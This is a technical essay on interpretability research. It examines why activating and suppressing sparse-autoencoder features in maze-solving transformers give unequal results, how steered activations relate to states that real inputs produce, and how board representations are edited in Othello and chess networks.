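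Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to three doses, then tested them at two doses in between, where the typical error was about 9% of a direction's range. In the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

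The evidence against a backup that switches on at some point is fairly good, since such a component would produce a bend rather than a line. The ratio of 52 to 16 is less informative, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and they say the ratio is specific to this selection. They also studied only one main task, at a single answer position.

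If their account holds for Terry, self-repair is a poor explanation of the asymmetry. Let $m$ be the logit for stepping through a door minus the logit for the next cell on the other route. Suppose that a connection feature with value $f$ raises $m$ by $wf$ and that the counterweights cancel a fraction $c$ of this:

$$m = m_0 + (1-c)\,wf.$$

Raising $f$ from 0 to its natural value $v$ increases $m$ by $(1-c)wv$. Lowering it from $v$ to 0 reduces $m$ by the same amount. A counterweight that responds in proportion therefore weakens activation as much as suppression. A backup that switches on only after a loss would weaken only suppression. That would explain the maze result, but Ahmad and colleagues found little sign of this kind of mechanism.

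Counterweights could still contribute indirectly, because their response levelled off at doses beyond a full swap. If 24 copies of a feature are a very large dose for the later layers, the counterweights might cancel a smaller share of it than they would of a normal signal. The cause would then again be the unequal edits. This is untested in mazes, and Ahmad and colleagues did not use SAE features.

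### Losing an answer and producing one

A language-model experiment seems to show the opposite asymmetry. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer a different question from the one in its prompt. For instance, they wanted it to name another state's capital when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that breaks the computation of the feed-forward networks into sparse features. They identified the relevant features with an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output on a given prompt, and grouped them by concept, such as "Texas" or "Austin".

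In each run, they suppressed features for the original answer and amplified features for the new one. As a control, they made the same edits to an equal number of random features from the same layers but outside the concept groups. The table gives the results at the standard strength.

| Question | Old answer gone, chosen features | New answer given, chosen features | Old answer gone, random features | New answer given, random features |
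|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 92.8% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
| Author of a book | 64.4% | 6.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a company | 64.4% | 23.5% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| First name of a painter | 37.8% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

Birardi and Paulo summarize this as "Suppression Is Easy; Steering Is Hard". Disrupting enough of the network will remove an answer regardless of what the features encode, but a new answer appears only if the amplified features encode it and it scores higher than every other answer. The results with random features strongly support this. For books, companies and paintings, random features removed the old answer more often than the chosen features did, but they almost never produced the new one. When Birardi and Paulo searched for the best combination of features and the best strength for each pair of questions, the new answer appeared in 72.8% of the runs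 on capitals and 77.8% of those on authors. With random features, the same search over strengths never produced the new answer in more than 7.6% of runs.

These results don't contradict the maze finding, because Birardi and Paulo did not compare suppression with activation. They used both in every run, and the columns are two ways of scoring the same run. Amplifying many features by a default factor of 20 may well remove the old answer even without suppression. The suppression was also stronger than zeroing. Birardi and Paulo describe it as driving each feature towards zero, but they also say they add −2 times the feature's original contribution to the stream. If the original contribution stays in place, this reverses the feature rather than removing it.

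The experiment shows how much the result depends on how the intervention is scored. In the maze study, the natural standard for suppression is a specific answer, the correct path through the edited maze. The six-cell maze from the previous section shows how much easier a looser standard would be to meet. In that maze, the list includes the extra connection (0,1) ↔ (1,1), the network has to get from (0,0) to (1,0), and the researcher sets that connection's feature to zero.

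| Path after suppression | Avoids the extra connection? | Correct for the edited maze? |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,2), (1,1), (1,0) | Yes | Yes |
| (0,0), (1,0) | Yes | No, it goes through a wall |
| (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), then stops | Yes | No, it never reaches the target |
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0) | No | No |

A researcher who checked only that the network avoided the connection would count three of these paths as successes. The equivalent check for activation, that the network uses the connection, is harder to pass by accident. A random step from (0,1) to one of the three neighbouring cells uses the connection one time in three and avoids it two times in three. The looser standard therefore favours suppression and could reverse the maze result. If Spies and colleagues did use a loose standard, suppression did worse despite this advantage, and the asymmetry would be more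 striking than it looks.

Using the same score for both edits can make the asymmetry disappear. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, they used the residual stream from whichever layer mattered most for predicting the next token, as estimated from gradients. They then selected features that were more active on either helpful or harmful responses, and added a positive amount to amplify them or a negative amount to suppress them. GPT-4o judged whether each edited response was better than the original. In the table, a number above 50% means the edit usually improved the response.

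| Edit | Responses should get | ScopeSAE | RouteSAE | TopK | Gated | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful features amplified | Better | 62.5% | 46.0% | 26.0% | 44.0% | 38.0% |
| Harmful features suppressed | Better | 62.9% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 46.0% |
| Helpful features suppressed | Worse | 35.0% | 50.0% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 50.0% |
| Harmful features amplified | Worse | 35.7% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 38.0% |

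The last two rows are weak evidence, because an edit that simply damages the model will also make its responses worse. Amplifying helpful features and suppressing harmful ones are better tests, since both have to improve the response. ScopeSAE's results are almost identical, at 62.5% and 62.9%. None of the other SAEs exceeded 50% on either test, and three of the four did better with suppression than with amplification. So amplification has no general advantage over suppression, although results from one small model and a single automated judge are not enough to show that the two are usually equal.

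Even with a matching score, counting successes can create an asymmetry where none exists. Suppose the logit difference $m$ is −2 when the connection is absent from the text and 8 when it is present, and the network goes through the door whenever $m$ is positive. An edit that covers half the distance in either direction ends at 3, so the network goes through the door in both cases. Activation therefore counts as a success and suppression as a failure, although both moved $m$ by 5. Activation had to cover only 20% of the distance to change the route, while suppression had to cover 80%. If the endpoints were −8 and 2, suppression would succeed and activation would fail.

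This could easily have happened in Terry, because its training included no mazes with two routes, so nothing forced its preference between the routes to be balanced around zero. A researcher can check whether it is balanced by recording $m$ for the original and edited mazes, given as plain text. Counterweights could also play a role, since they make edits in both directions fall short.

### An experiment that could decide between them

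The unequal edits and the surviving cell tokens seem the most likely causes of Terry's asymmetry. Both follow from the experiment's design, and neither requires Terry to have a special repair mechanism. A better experiment would start with pairs of mazes in which activating a feature in one is the reverse of suppressing it in the other.

A pair of mazes could be made from a full 5×5 maze with a dead end far from the route. The second maze would replace the connection to that dead end with one that opens a shorter route, at the same position in the connection list. This would cut off the dead end but leave the rest of the list, the origin and the target unchanged. Both lists would have 24 connections, so the pair could also be used to test Stan, although Stan would still have to handle a loop. The researcher would keep only the pairs in which the network solves both mazes when they are given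 as text.

To test activation, the researcher runs the network on the first maze and, at the one semicolon where the lists differ, replaces the two connection features' values with those from the second maze. To test suppression, the researcher runs the network on the second maze and copies in the values from the first. In Stan, the researcher would also copy feature 1422. Both edits then change the same features at the same position by the same amount, and the correct path after each edit is the path the unedited network produces for the other maze.

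If activation still worked better, the researcher could copy over more of the other maze's internal state, one step at a time.

| Copied from the other maze, after the first layer | Explanation supported if suppression catches up here |
|---|---|
| The connection features at one semicolon | The original edits were unequal |
| The whole vector at that semicolon | Other features or the SAE error held the connection |
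| The vectors at the three preceding tokens as well | Later layers read the connection from the cell tokens |
| The vectors at every later position, including the path | The first layer had already copied the connection elsewhere |

At the last stage, the network's state is identical to its state on the other maze, so both edits must succeed. The experiment therefore tests only how soon each edit succeeds.

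Recording $m$ at several doses would distinguish the remaining explanations. If the two edits move $m$ equally far but produce different numbers of successes, the cause is the position of the threshold. If $m$ changes linearly in both directions but falls short of the other maze's value, counterweights are one possible reason. A backup that switches on after a loss should appear as a bend in $m$ where suppression has removed most of the feature.

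Measuring the gap to within five percentage points takes roughly 770 mazes for each type of edit if about half of the edits succeed. The paired design may need fewer, and the software can generate as many as required. The researcher should also repeat both edits with random features, since Birardi and Paulo's results show how often a meaningless edit can remove an answer. Then activating the feature at all 24 semicolons, as in the published experiment, would measure how much of Terry's original advantage came from repetition.

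## Whether any token sequence produces the same internal state

When researchers switch on a connection feature, they change the network's internal state directly. If some token sequence also produces the resulting state, the experiment shows how the network behaves in ordinary operation. Otherwise, the result needs more careful interpretation.

There are three tests of whether a token sequence can reproduce the effect of an edit to the internal state. The strictest requires the edited state to equal one that a real token sequence produces. A weaker one requires only that it lie close to such a state. The third compares only outputs, and requires the network to do what it would have done if someone had edited the tokens instead.

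An edit that passes the equality test at every position also passes the other two, because from there on the network computes exactly what it would compute for the text. The reverse doesn't hold. Spies and colleagues applied none of the three tests. They compared the steered path with the correct path through the edited maze, which is usually equivalent to comparing outputs if the network can solve that maze as text. Stan can't, so its steered path can match the correct path without matching the path it would produce from the text.

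### Stan and the extra connection

Stan fails when a maze lists more connections than its training mazes did. But when Spies and colleagues activated the feature for an extra connection without changing the text, Stan acted as if that connection existed in 35% of cases. So Stan can sometimes use a connection that it couldn't have handled if it had been added to the text.

They attribute the failure to Stan's position embeddings and say the later path-finding still works. In a full 5×5 training maze, the list of connections ends at position 96, and the origin, target and path follow. A 25th connection takes up positions 97 to 100, which never held connections in those mazes, and pushes everything after it four places along. Past position 100, the first-layer heads also start copying the wrong connection to each semicolon, so an even longer list damages the map while Stan is building it. Switching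 on a feature avoids both problems, because the text keeps its usual length and the new connection enters after the first layer. If the remaining five layers then find the right route, they must be able to plan with a connection that the first layer didn't supply.

This explanation is reasonable, but the 35% success rate only partly supports it. Some of the successes may also be trivial, because Spies and colleagues don't say whether they excluded pairs whose route the new connection doesn't affect. In the six-cell maze used earlier, a network that ignored the edit would score 47% with those pairs included.

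The edit was also incomplete. In Stan's compositional code, each connection involves a specific feature and the shared feature 1422, and the researchers switched on only the specific one. Feature 1422 kept its value for the connection already at each semicolon, which may be wrong for the added one. Copying both features from a real example might raise the success rate, or it might lower it because feature 1422 would then have the wrong value for the existing connection.

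Adding a connection to a full maze lengthens the list of connections and also creates a loop. To separate the two effects, a researcher could use the mazes from the previous section in which a new connection replaces a dead end. These have a loop but only 24 connections. If Stan solves them as text but fails when the dead end is added back to the list, length is the problem. If it fails at both, the position embeddings can't be the whole explanation.

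### What a semicolon can hold

The activation edit matches no ordinary maze text because it puts the added connection at all 24 semicolons of a full 5×5 maze, alongside the connection already there. Writing the added connection 24 times wouldn't reproduce the edit, because the maze's own connections would be missing.

The mismatch is especially clear at the first semicolon, which comes after the opening marker and a single connection. A transformer's state at one position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The 7×7 lattice has 84 possible connections, and the list can give each one in two orders, so maze texts can produce only 168 different states at the first semicolon, each following just one connection.

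Text that doesn't describe a maze might come closer to the edited state. With a vocabulary of 60 tokens, there are 60³, or 216,000, ways to fill the three places between the opening marker and the first semicolon. A researcher could quickly run all of them through Terry's first layer and measure which comes closest.

Listing the new connection in the text changes the network's states at different positions than the feature edit does. If the text adds the connection at the end of the list, the first 24 semicolons have the same states as in the original maze, because nothing before them has changed. The feature edit changes the states at all 24, so at these positions the steered run is further than the unedited run from the run on the edited text. This difference doesn't mean the edit failed, so comparing the runs semicolon by semicolon would be misleading. The comparison has to use later positions,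 where the network combines the connections, or a pair of mazes whose lists differ at only one place.

### Why an exact match almost never happens

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely produces an internal state that no prompt produces. The function from prompts to internal states is therefore not surjective, meaning that it does not reach every point in its target space.

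Prompts are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the set of possible prompts is countable, and it is finite if their length is limited. A network with a vocabulary of 60 tokens and 512 positions, like Stan, has about $10^{910}$ possible sequences, each of which determines one state at its last position. These states are isolated points in a continuous 512-dimensional space. They take up no volume, so a randomly chosen vector has zero probability of matching one of them.

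A steered state isn't a randomly chosen vector, however, so Mishra and colleagues need a further argument. They take a steered prompt and any candidate prompt that might match it, and define the squared distance between the two states:

$$g(\Theta, v) = \lVert r'_k - (r_i + v) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for all the network's weights, $v$ is the steering vector, $r_i$ is the state to which steering adds $v$, and $r'_k$ is the candidate's state. The steered state and the candidate's state match only where $g = 0$.

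If the network's activation functions are analytic, meaning that a Taylor series describes them around every point, then $g$ is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. So a single choice of weights and vector with $g > 0$ shows that matches have probability zero. Mishra and colleagues choose $v = 0$, where an earlier theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues guarantees that different prompts almost surely have different states. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero. By the earlier theorem, the states also stay different after a finite number of training steps, and Mishra and colleagues use this to extend the result to trained networks.

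The proof needs another step for real steering vectors, because researchers compute them from the network itself, usually as the difference between its mean activations on two sets of prompts. This makes $v$ a function of the same weights as the states, so the proof can't treat it as an independent random choice. But the function is still analytic, and Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the steered and natural states differ. They assume that each set has at least two prompts, with some variety in their lengths and tokens.

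An adversary could also choose the vector to be the exact difference between two natural states. Adding it to the first state then produces the second at that position, but Mishra and colleagues prove that adding the same vector at the next position almost surely breaks the match.

These theorems don't directly cover the maze edits. They concern a fixed vector that the researcher adds at every position, whereas clamping an SAE feature adds an amount that depends on the input, and only at semicolons. They also require analytic activation functions such as GELU or tanh, but the SAE's encoder uses ReLU, which isn't analytic because it has a corner at zero. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, though an experiment with a language model compressed to four-bit weights gave similar results. The basic counting argument probably still applies, since the distance that clamping moves the state would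 match the distance between the states two texts produce only by coincidence.

Requiring an edited state to exactly equal one that some token sequence produces is a poor test of an intervention. Adding a millionth to one coordinate of a natural state would almost surely make it unreachable. The unedited SAE reconstruction differs slightly from the original vector, so it would almost certainly fail too, even though Terry takes the same path with it. Every partial edit fails, including a careful interchange intervention that copies one natural value, so the test can't distinguish a faithful edit from a destructive one.

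### Trying to turn states back into text

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts with SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the internal states it produces. SipIt tries every vocabulary token at the first position, keeps the one whose state matches, and repeats this at each later position. For a prompt of $N$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $V$, this takes at most $N \times V$ trials, compared with $V^N$ for a search through all prompts.

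The experiment used small versions of three language models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and two steering vectors, with ten test prompts for each vector. SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered states in all three models, but when given steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

That failure is more conclusive than one would expect from such a small sample. The state at the first position depends on only one token, so trying the whole vocabulary covers every possibility there. The failure therefore rules out any prompt that produces the same states at the same positions. A longer prompt might still produce a matching state at a later position, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge.

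They then forced a match by picking the token with the nearest state at each position. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, even with strong steering, and the model's response to the recovered prompt was always unsteered. They also put a steered response in the Llama model's prompt and instructed the model to copy it. The model reproduced the response word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones, so two runs can produce the same output through different internal states.

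Running SipIt on the maze networks would take very little compute. The edit doesn't touch the first three tokens after the opening marker, so their states already identify them, provided that different texts always have different states. SipIt would then have only 60 continuations to try at the first edited semicolon. The search records the distance from the edited state to the state each continuation produces, so it would also measure closeness, which Mishra and colleagues left for future work.

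### How ordinary values combine into an unusual state

Even when an edit uses only natural values, it can put them together in a combination that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with a circle. Suppose that a network's natural states for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A researcher takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, and gets (1, 1). Its distance from the origin is

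$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41,$$

so the new state lies well outside the disc. The proof extends to almost any shape. Among convex shapes, only boxes whose sides line up with the coordinates contain every combination that such patching can produce.

The maze edit has the same geometry. We can use two of Terry's connection features as coordinates and, for simplicity, give each the value 1 when its connection is present and 0 when it is absent. Ordinary semicolons can be at (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0). The edit moves a semicolon that already has the first connection from (1, 0) to (1, 1), a combination that ordinary semicolons don't have, although each value is normal on its own.

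The mismatch may be larger in Stan. The largest feature value that Spies and colleagues show for the connection (4,4) ↔ (4,5) is 12.0, while all active features in Stan's SAE add up to 9.5 on average. Setting this feature to 12.0 when it is inactive therefore adds more than the average total of all active features.

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move the states of language models: adding a difference in means, swapping directions found by Boundless DAS (a variant of distributed alignment search), and passing the state through an SAE. They compared edited states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states.

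The SAE result concerns plain reconstruction, with no feature changed. Clamping a feature would shift the state further. The size of the reconstruction effect depends on the SAE. Grant and colleagues used one for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and the maze SAEs reconstruct their networks' states very accurately. Grant and colleagues also stress that divergence doesn't invalidate a method. Whether it does harm depends on how the later layers respond to it and on what the researcher wants to claim.

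### When the difference matters

A difference is harmless if the rest of the network ignores it. If the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, any change $v$ with $Wv = 0$ has no effect, since

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.$$

Grant and colleagues extend this idea from a single matrix to all the later layers combined. In the maze networks, the 24 copies of a connection would be harmless in this sense if the later layers responded only to whether the connection appears. The edit could then support the claim that the feature controls the route, but not a claim about how later attention heads search the list, because it changes what those heads find.

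The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are parts of a network that stay inactive in natural states and start to affect the output only after an intervention. They built a small example in which a ReLU layer turns four inputs, $h_1$ to $h_4$, into three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75\,h_1 + 0.25\,h_2 + 0.5\,h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$

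$$u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network chooses class A if the sum of the three units is positive. Each class has two natural states. The researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Input $h$ | Hidden units $u$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
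| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but the first works entirely through the third unit, which is never active in natural states. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that this edit had triggered the normal mechanism for class A. The second edit did trigger it, at least in the sense that the first unit responds as it does to a natural A.

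Grant and colleagues suggest exposing such cases by moving the edited state to the nearest point between the natural A states. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum falls to zero, and they take this to confirm that the divergence caused the effect. The example supports that conclusion only weakly, because the second edited state moves to the same point and also loses its effect, although it used a natural unit. The point is the average of the two A states, and the network doesn't classify even that average as A. Recording which units become active is a more informative check.

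A hidden pathway can also lie dormant until the context changes. In an extension of the example, a second input provides context and can push the network towards a third class, C. After the first edit, the network chooses C once the context value passes 0.75, but in natural states the value must pass 1.25. Between these values, the edit causes an error that doesn't appear in other contexts. For mazes, this is a reason to test each edited connection with many origins and targets, since a feature that gives the right route from one corner could disrupt the route from another.

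Distance alone doesn't show which kind of divergence has occurred. *Why Steering Works* (2026) takes the common view that stronger steering moves states further from natural ones and makes the output less reliable, but this is an assumption of its model. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three SAE features together in three language models and compared the effect with that of random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. Only the feature edits damaged unrelated tasks. Evidently, an edit along directions the network uses can do more harm than an equally large edit along directions it mostly doesn't use.

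Later layers may also undo part of an edit. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural states lie in separate basins, that successive layers pull disturbed states back into them, and that steering works by pushing a state from one basin into another. If the maze networks behave this way, an edited state that no token sequence produces could still end up close to the state that the edited maze produces, so exact equality after the first layer would matter less. But this is a hypothesis about language models, and applying it to Stan or Terry would require observing that the states converge.

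### Training an intervention to stay close

Since mean-difference and swapping methods often leave the natural range, Grant and colleagues propose penalizing this while distributed alignment search learns its directions. The network's weights stay fixed. For each edit, the method first averages natural states that already have the intended combination of values. If $\hat{h}$ is the edited state and $h_{CL}$ is this average, the penalty is

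$$L_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL}).$$

Training minimizes $L_{DAS} + \varepsilon L_{CL}$, where $L_{DAS}$ measures whether the edit produces the right output and $\varepsilon$ sets the weight of the penalty $L_{CL}$. On a seven-billion-parameter language model, small values of $\varepsilon$ reduced the divergence without making the edits less accurate.

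In an artificial task with ten classes, a version that used only a penalty of this kind cut the earth mover's distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% either way. The benefit appeared when the directions were trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 training runs, larger divergence went with lower accuracy on the unfamiliar classes and accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. This is useful evidence that closeness matters, although the setting was very simple and the runs mixed different training methods. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the distance doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

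The penalty can't be applied unchanged to an SAE feature because the feature's direction is already fixed. A researcher could still use the same average as a target and choose the feature values that bring the edited vector closest to it. For mazes, the target would be the average state at semicolons that close the connection in question. Edits can also follow a curved path. On simple tasks such as working out what day is four days after Monday, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that a curved path fitted to natural states gave more natural outputs than a straight line from one state to another.

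### Comparing the steered run with the edited text

The most useful check for a maze network is to give it the edited maze as text and compare that run with the steered one. The equal-length pairs from the previous section suit this well because the two lists in each pair differ at only one place and every other token keeps its position.

The researcher runs the first maze as text, the second maze as text, and the first maze with its features edited to match the second. At the semicolon where the lists differ, the edited vector should be close to the second maze's vector. A simple distance may understate an unusual combination of features. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the models that score language-model responses, provides a check based on the Mahalanobis distance:

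$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average natural state and $\Sigma$ is the covariance, which describes how natural states vary. A small shift makes a state much more unusual by this measure if natural states hardly vary in that direction. The measure suits the maze edits because exactly one connection feature is normally active at a semicolon. If the features have similar natural values, their total hardly varies, and a second active connection should stand out. Nadaf also labels an unusual state harmful if it has a large effect on the output. That rule shouldn't be used here, since a successful edit is supposed to have a large effect.

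The researcher then follows the three runs through the later layers, at the marker that opens the path and at each cell up to the point where the two routes split. Beyond that point the runs contain different path tokens, so their states would differ anyway. If $o$, $e$ and $s$ are the states of the original, edited-text and steered runs at layer $\ell$, a convenient measure is

$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\lVert s_\ell - e_\ell \rVert}{\lVert o_\ell - e_\ell \rVert}.$$

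Immediately after the first layer, $\rho$ is exactly 1 at these positions, because the edit has so far changed only a semicolon. $\rho$ should fall as later attention heads carry the edit forward. A value of 0 means the steered run is identical to the text run, and a value above 1 means it has moved further away.

Suppose that, in two dimensions, $o$ is (0, 0), $e$ is (4, 0) and $s$ is (3, 2). Steering has reproduced three quarters of the natural change, but it has also pushed the state 2 units sideways. The steered state is therefore 2.24 units from $e$, and $\rho$ is 0.56. To judge whether that distance is large, the researcher can run the model on shuffled versions of the edited maze's list, which all describe the same maze, and measure how far apart the resulting states are. If they are typically 0.5 apart, the steered state is well outside the normal range.

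The last comparison is between the paths and should include the next-cell probabilities at the point where they split. The combined results matter more than any single result.

| Later states | Paths | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Steered run approaches the text run | Same | The edit has much the same effect as listing the connection |
| Runs stay apart | Same | The feature controls the route, possibly through a hidden pathway |
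| Steered run approaches the text run | Different | The remaining difference matters, or the two routes are almost equally likely |
| Runs stay apart | Different | The edit doesn't reproduce the effect of the text |

All four interpretations assume that the network can solve the edited maze when it is given as text. When the network can't, as when Stan is given a 25th connection, a steered run that matched the text run would also fail. The researcher should then score the steered path against the maze itself and use the equal-length pairs to compare internal states.

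## Feature interventions in games, language models and driving

Researchers have also edited the internal states of networks that play Othello, solve Sokoban puzzles, write rhyming couplets and plan a car's path. These experiments can show how far the maze findings hold elsewhere only if the edits are comparable, and often they aren't. Spies and colleagues edited SAE features, as did the driving study. The Othello studies edited directions found with probes, the Sokoban study edited whole channels of the network, and the couplet study edited transcoder features. Comparisons also depend on how researchers scored each edit, whether they tried editing in both directions, and whether they compared the result with a real change to the input.

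### Editing the board in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The input listed only the moves, not the state of the board. On new games, the next move it predicted as most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time.

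Li and colleagues then trained probes to work out from the residual stream whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, while small non-linear ones got as few as 1.7% wrong. To edit the board, they chose a target board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single disc, and adjusted the stream until the probe reported $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L\big(p(x), B'\big)}{\partial x}$$

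Here $p$ is the probe, $L$ measures how far its output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the size of each step.

Editing a single layer wasn't enough. In one example, they flipped a disc after the fifth layer, but one layer later the probe's output had returned to the original colour, because that layer still had access to unedited information from earlier in the game. They got the best results by repeating the edit in each of the last five layers. Something similar may happen in Terry, where later layers can still recover a suppressed connection from the text.

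To score an edit, Li and colleagues counted the legal moves on the edited board, took that many of the network's most probable moves, and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves they missed. Suppose a row is black, white, white, empty, and it is black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because that traps both white discs. If an edit turns the second white disc black, the empty square has a black disc next to it, and this row no longer makes the move legal. So the edit has to change the prediction for a square other than the one edited. An edit that only made the edited square's own token more likely would fail, because an occupied square is never a legal move.

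Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they labelled discs as black or white, while the network encodes them as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues could then edit the network's representation of the board by adding a multiple of a probe direction to the residual stream at every layer.

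| Edit | Method | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, board reachable in play | Non-linear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, board unreachable in play | Non-linear probe | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Linear direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Flip a disc, second half of the game | Linear direction | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Erase a disc | Linear direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
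| Subtract "just flipped" | Linear direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

These are average errors per board. The network's number of predicted moves always equals the number of legal ones, so each wrong move comes with a missed one, and a board with any errors has at least two. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the network got every legal move right on at least 94% of the boards. The column without the edit gives the score of a network that ignores the edit completely, a baseline that the maze study lacks.

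Erasing a disc resembles suppressing a maze connection, since the move that placed the disc is still in the input. Erasure worked almost perfectly, so suppression can succeed even when the information remains in the input, if researchers repeat the edit at every layer. But erasure is weaker evidence than flipping that the model represents a board. Li and colleagues point out that a linear function of the move list is enough to identify the occupied squares, and the erased square may itself become a legal move, so an edit that only promoted its token could account for part of the success.

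It is also unclear whether erasing counts as suppression. Nanda and colleagues found that the "empty" direction was nearly opposite to the vectors that the first layer's attention heads write when they copy a played move to later positions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. Adding "empty" is therefore roughly the same as subtracting "played". Immediately after these heads, the probe identified empty squares with 98.9% accuracy. The first-layer heads in Stan and Terry similarly copy the cells of each connection.

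Subtracting the "just flipped" direction is a clearer case of suppression. It removed about 71% of the errors, compared with 96% for flipping a disc with a linear direction. The gap resembles the maze asymmetry, but the two edits concern different information. The subtraction leaves the network's encoding of who owns each disc in place. Nanda and colleagues don't report the reverse edit, adding "just flipped" to a disc that had kept its colour.

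In the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the network has a shortcut for crowded boards. Editing the board still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11 in this half. An edit can therefore succeed even when the network has other ways of finding the legal moves.

The results for unreachable boards, which no sequence of legal moves can produce, resemble Stan's success with an extra connection. The Othello network predicted the right moves for these boards at least as accurately as for reachable ones, whereas Stan succeeded in only 35% of cases. The Othello network's task was easier in one respect, because it had to predict only the next moves, while Stan had to plan a whole path. For reachable boards, researchers could have compared the edited run with a real game that leads to the same position.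 Both Othello studies instead used the rules of the game as their standard, just as the maze study used the correct path.

### SAE features in Othello and chess

These Othello edits used probes, so they show that a network can depend on a board representation, but not that SAE features are a good way to change it. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how well SAE features match the board. They trained more than 500 SAEs on the same Othello network and more than 500 on a chess network of the same design. The chess network had learned from 16 million human games and made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

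They used two scores. Coverage takes each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and finds the single feature that predicts it best:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Here $G$ is the set of facts, and $\phi_{i,t}$ indicates whether feature $i$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum, in which case it counts as on. $F_1$ combines precision, the share of the feature's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it detects. The second score, reconstruction, measures how much of the board can be recovered by combining every feature that has a precision of at least 95% for some fact.

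| Best result | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The gap between coverage and reconstruction matters for interventions. The Othello results look much like a case in which three features all signal a white disc on the same square, each without false alarms but each in a different third of the positions where the disc is present. Each feature alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.5. Together they detect the disc every time, which gives an $F_1$ of 1.

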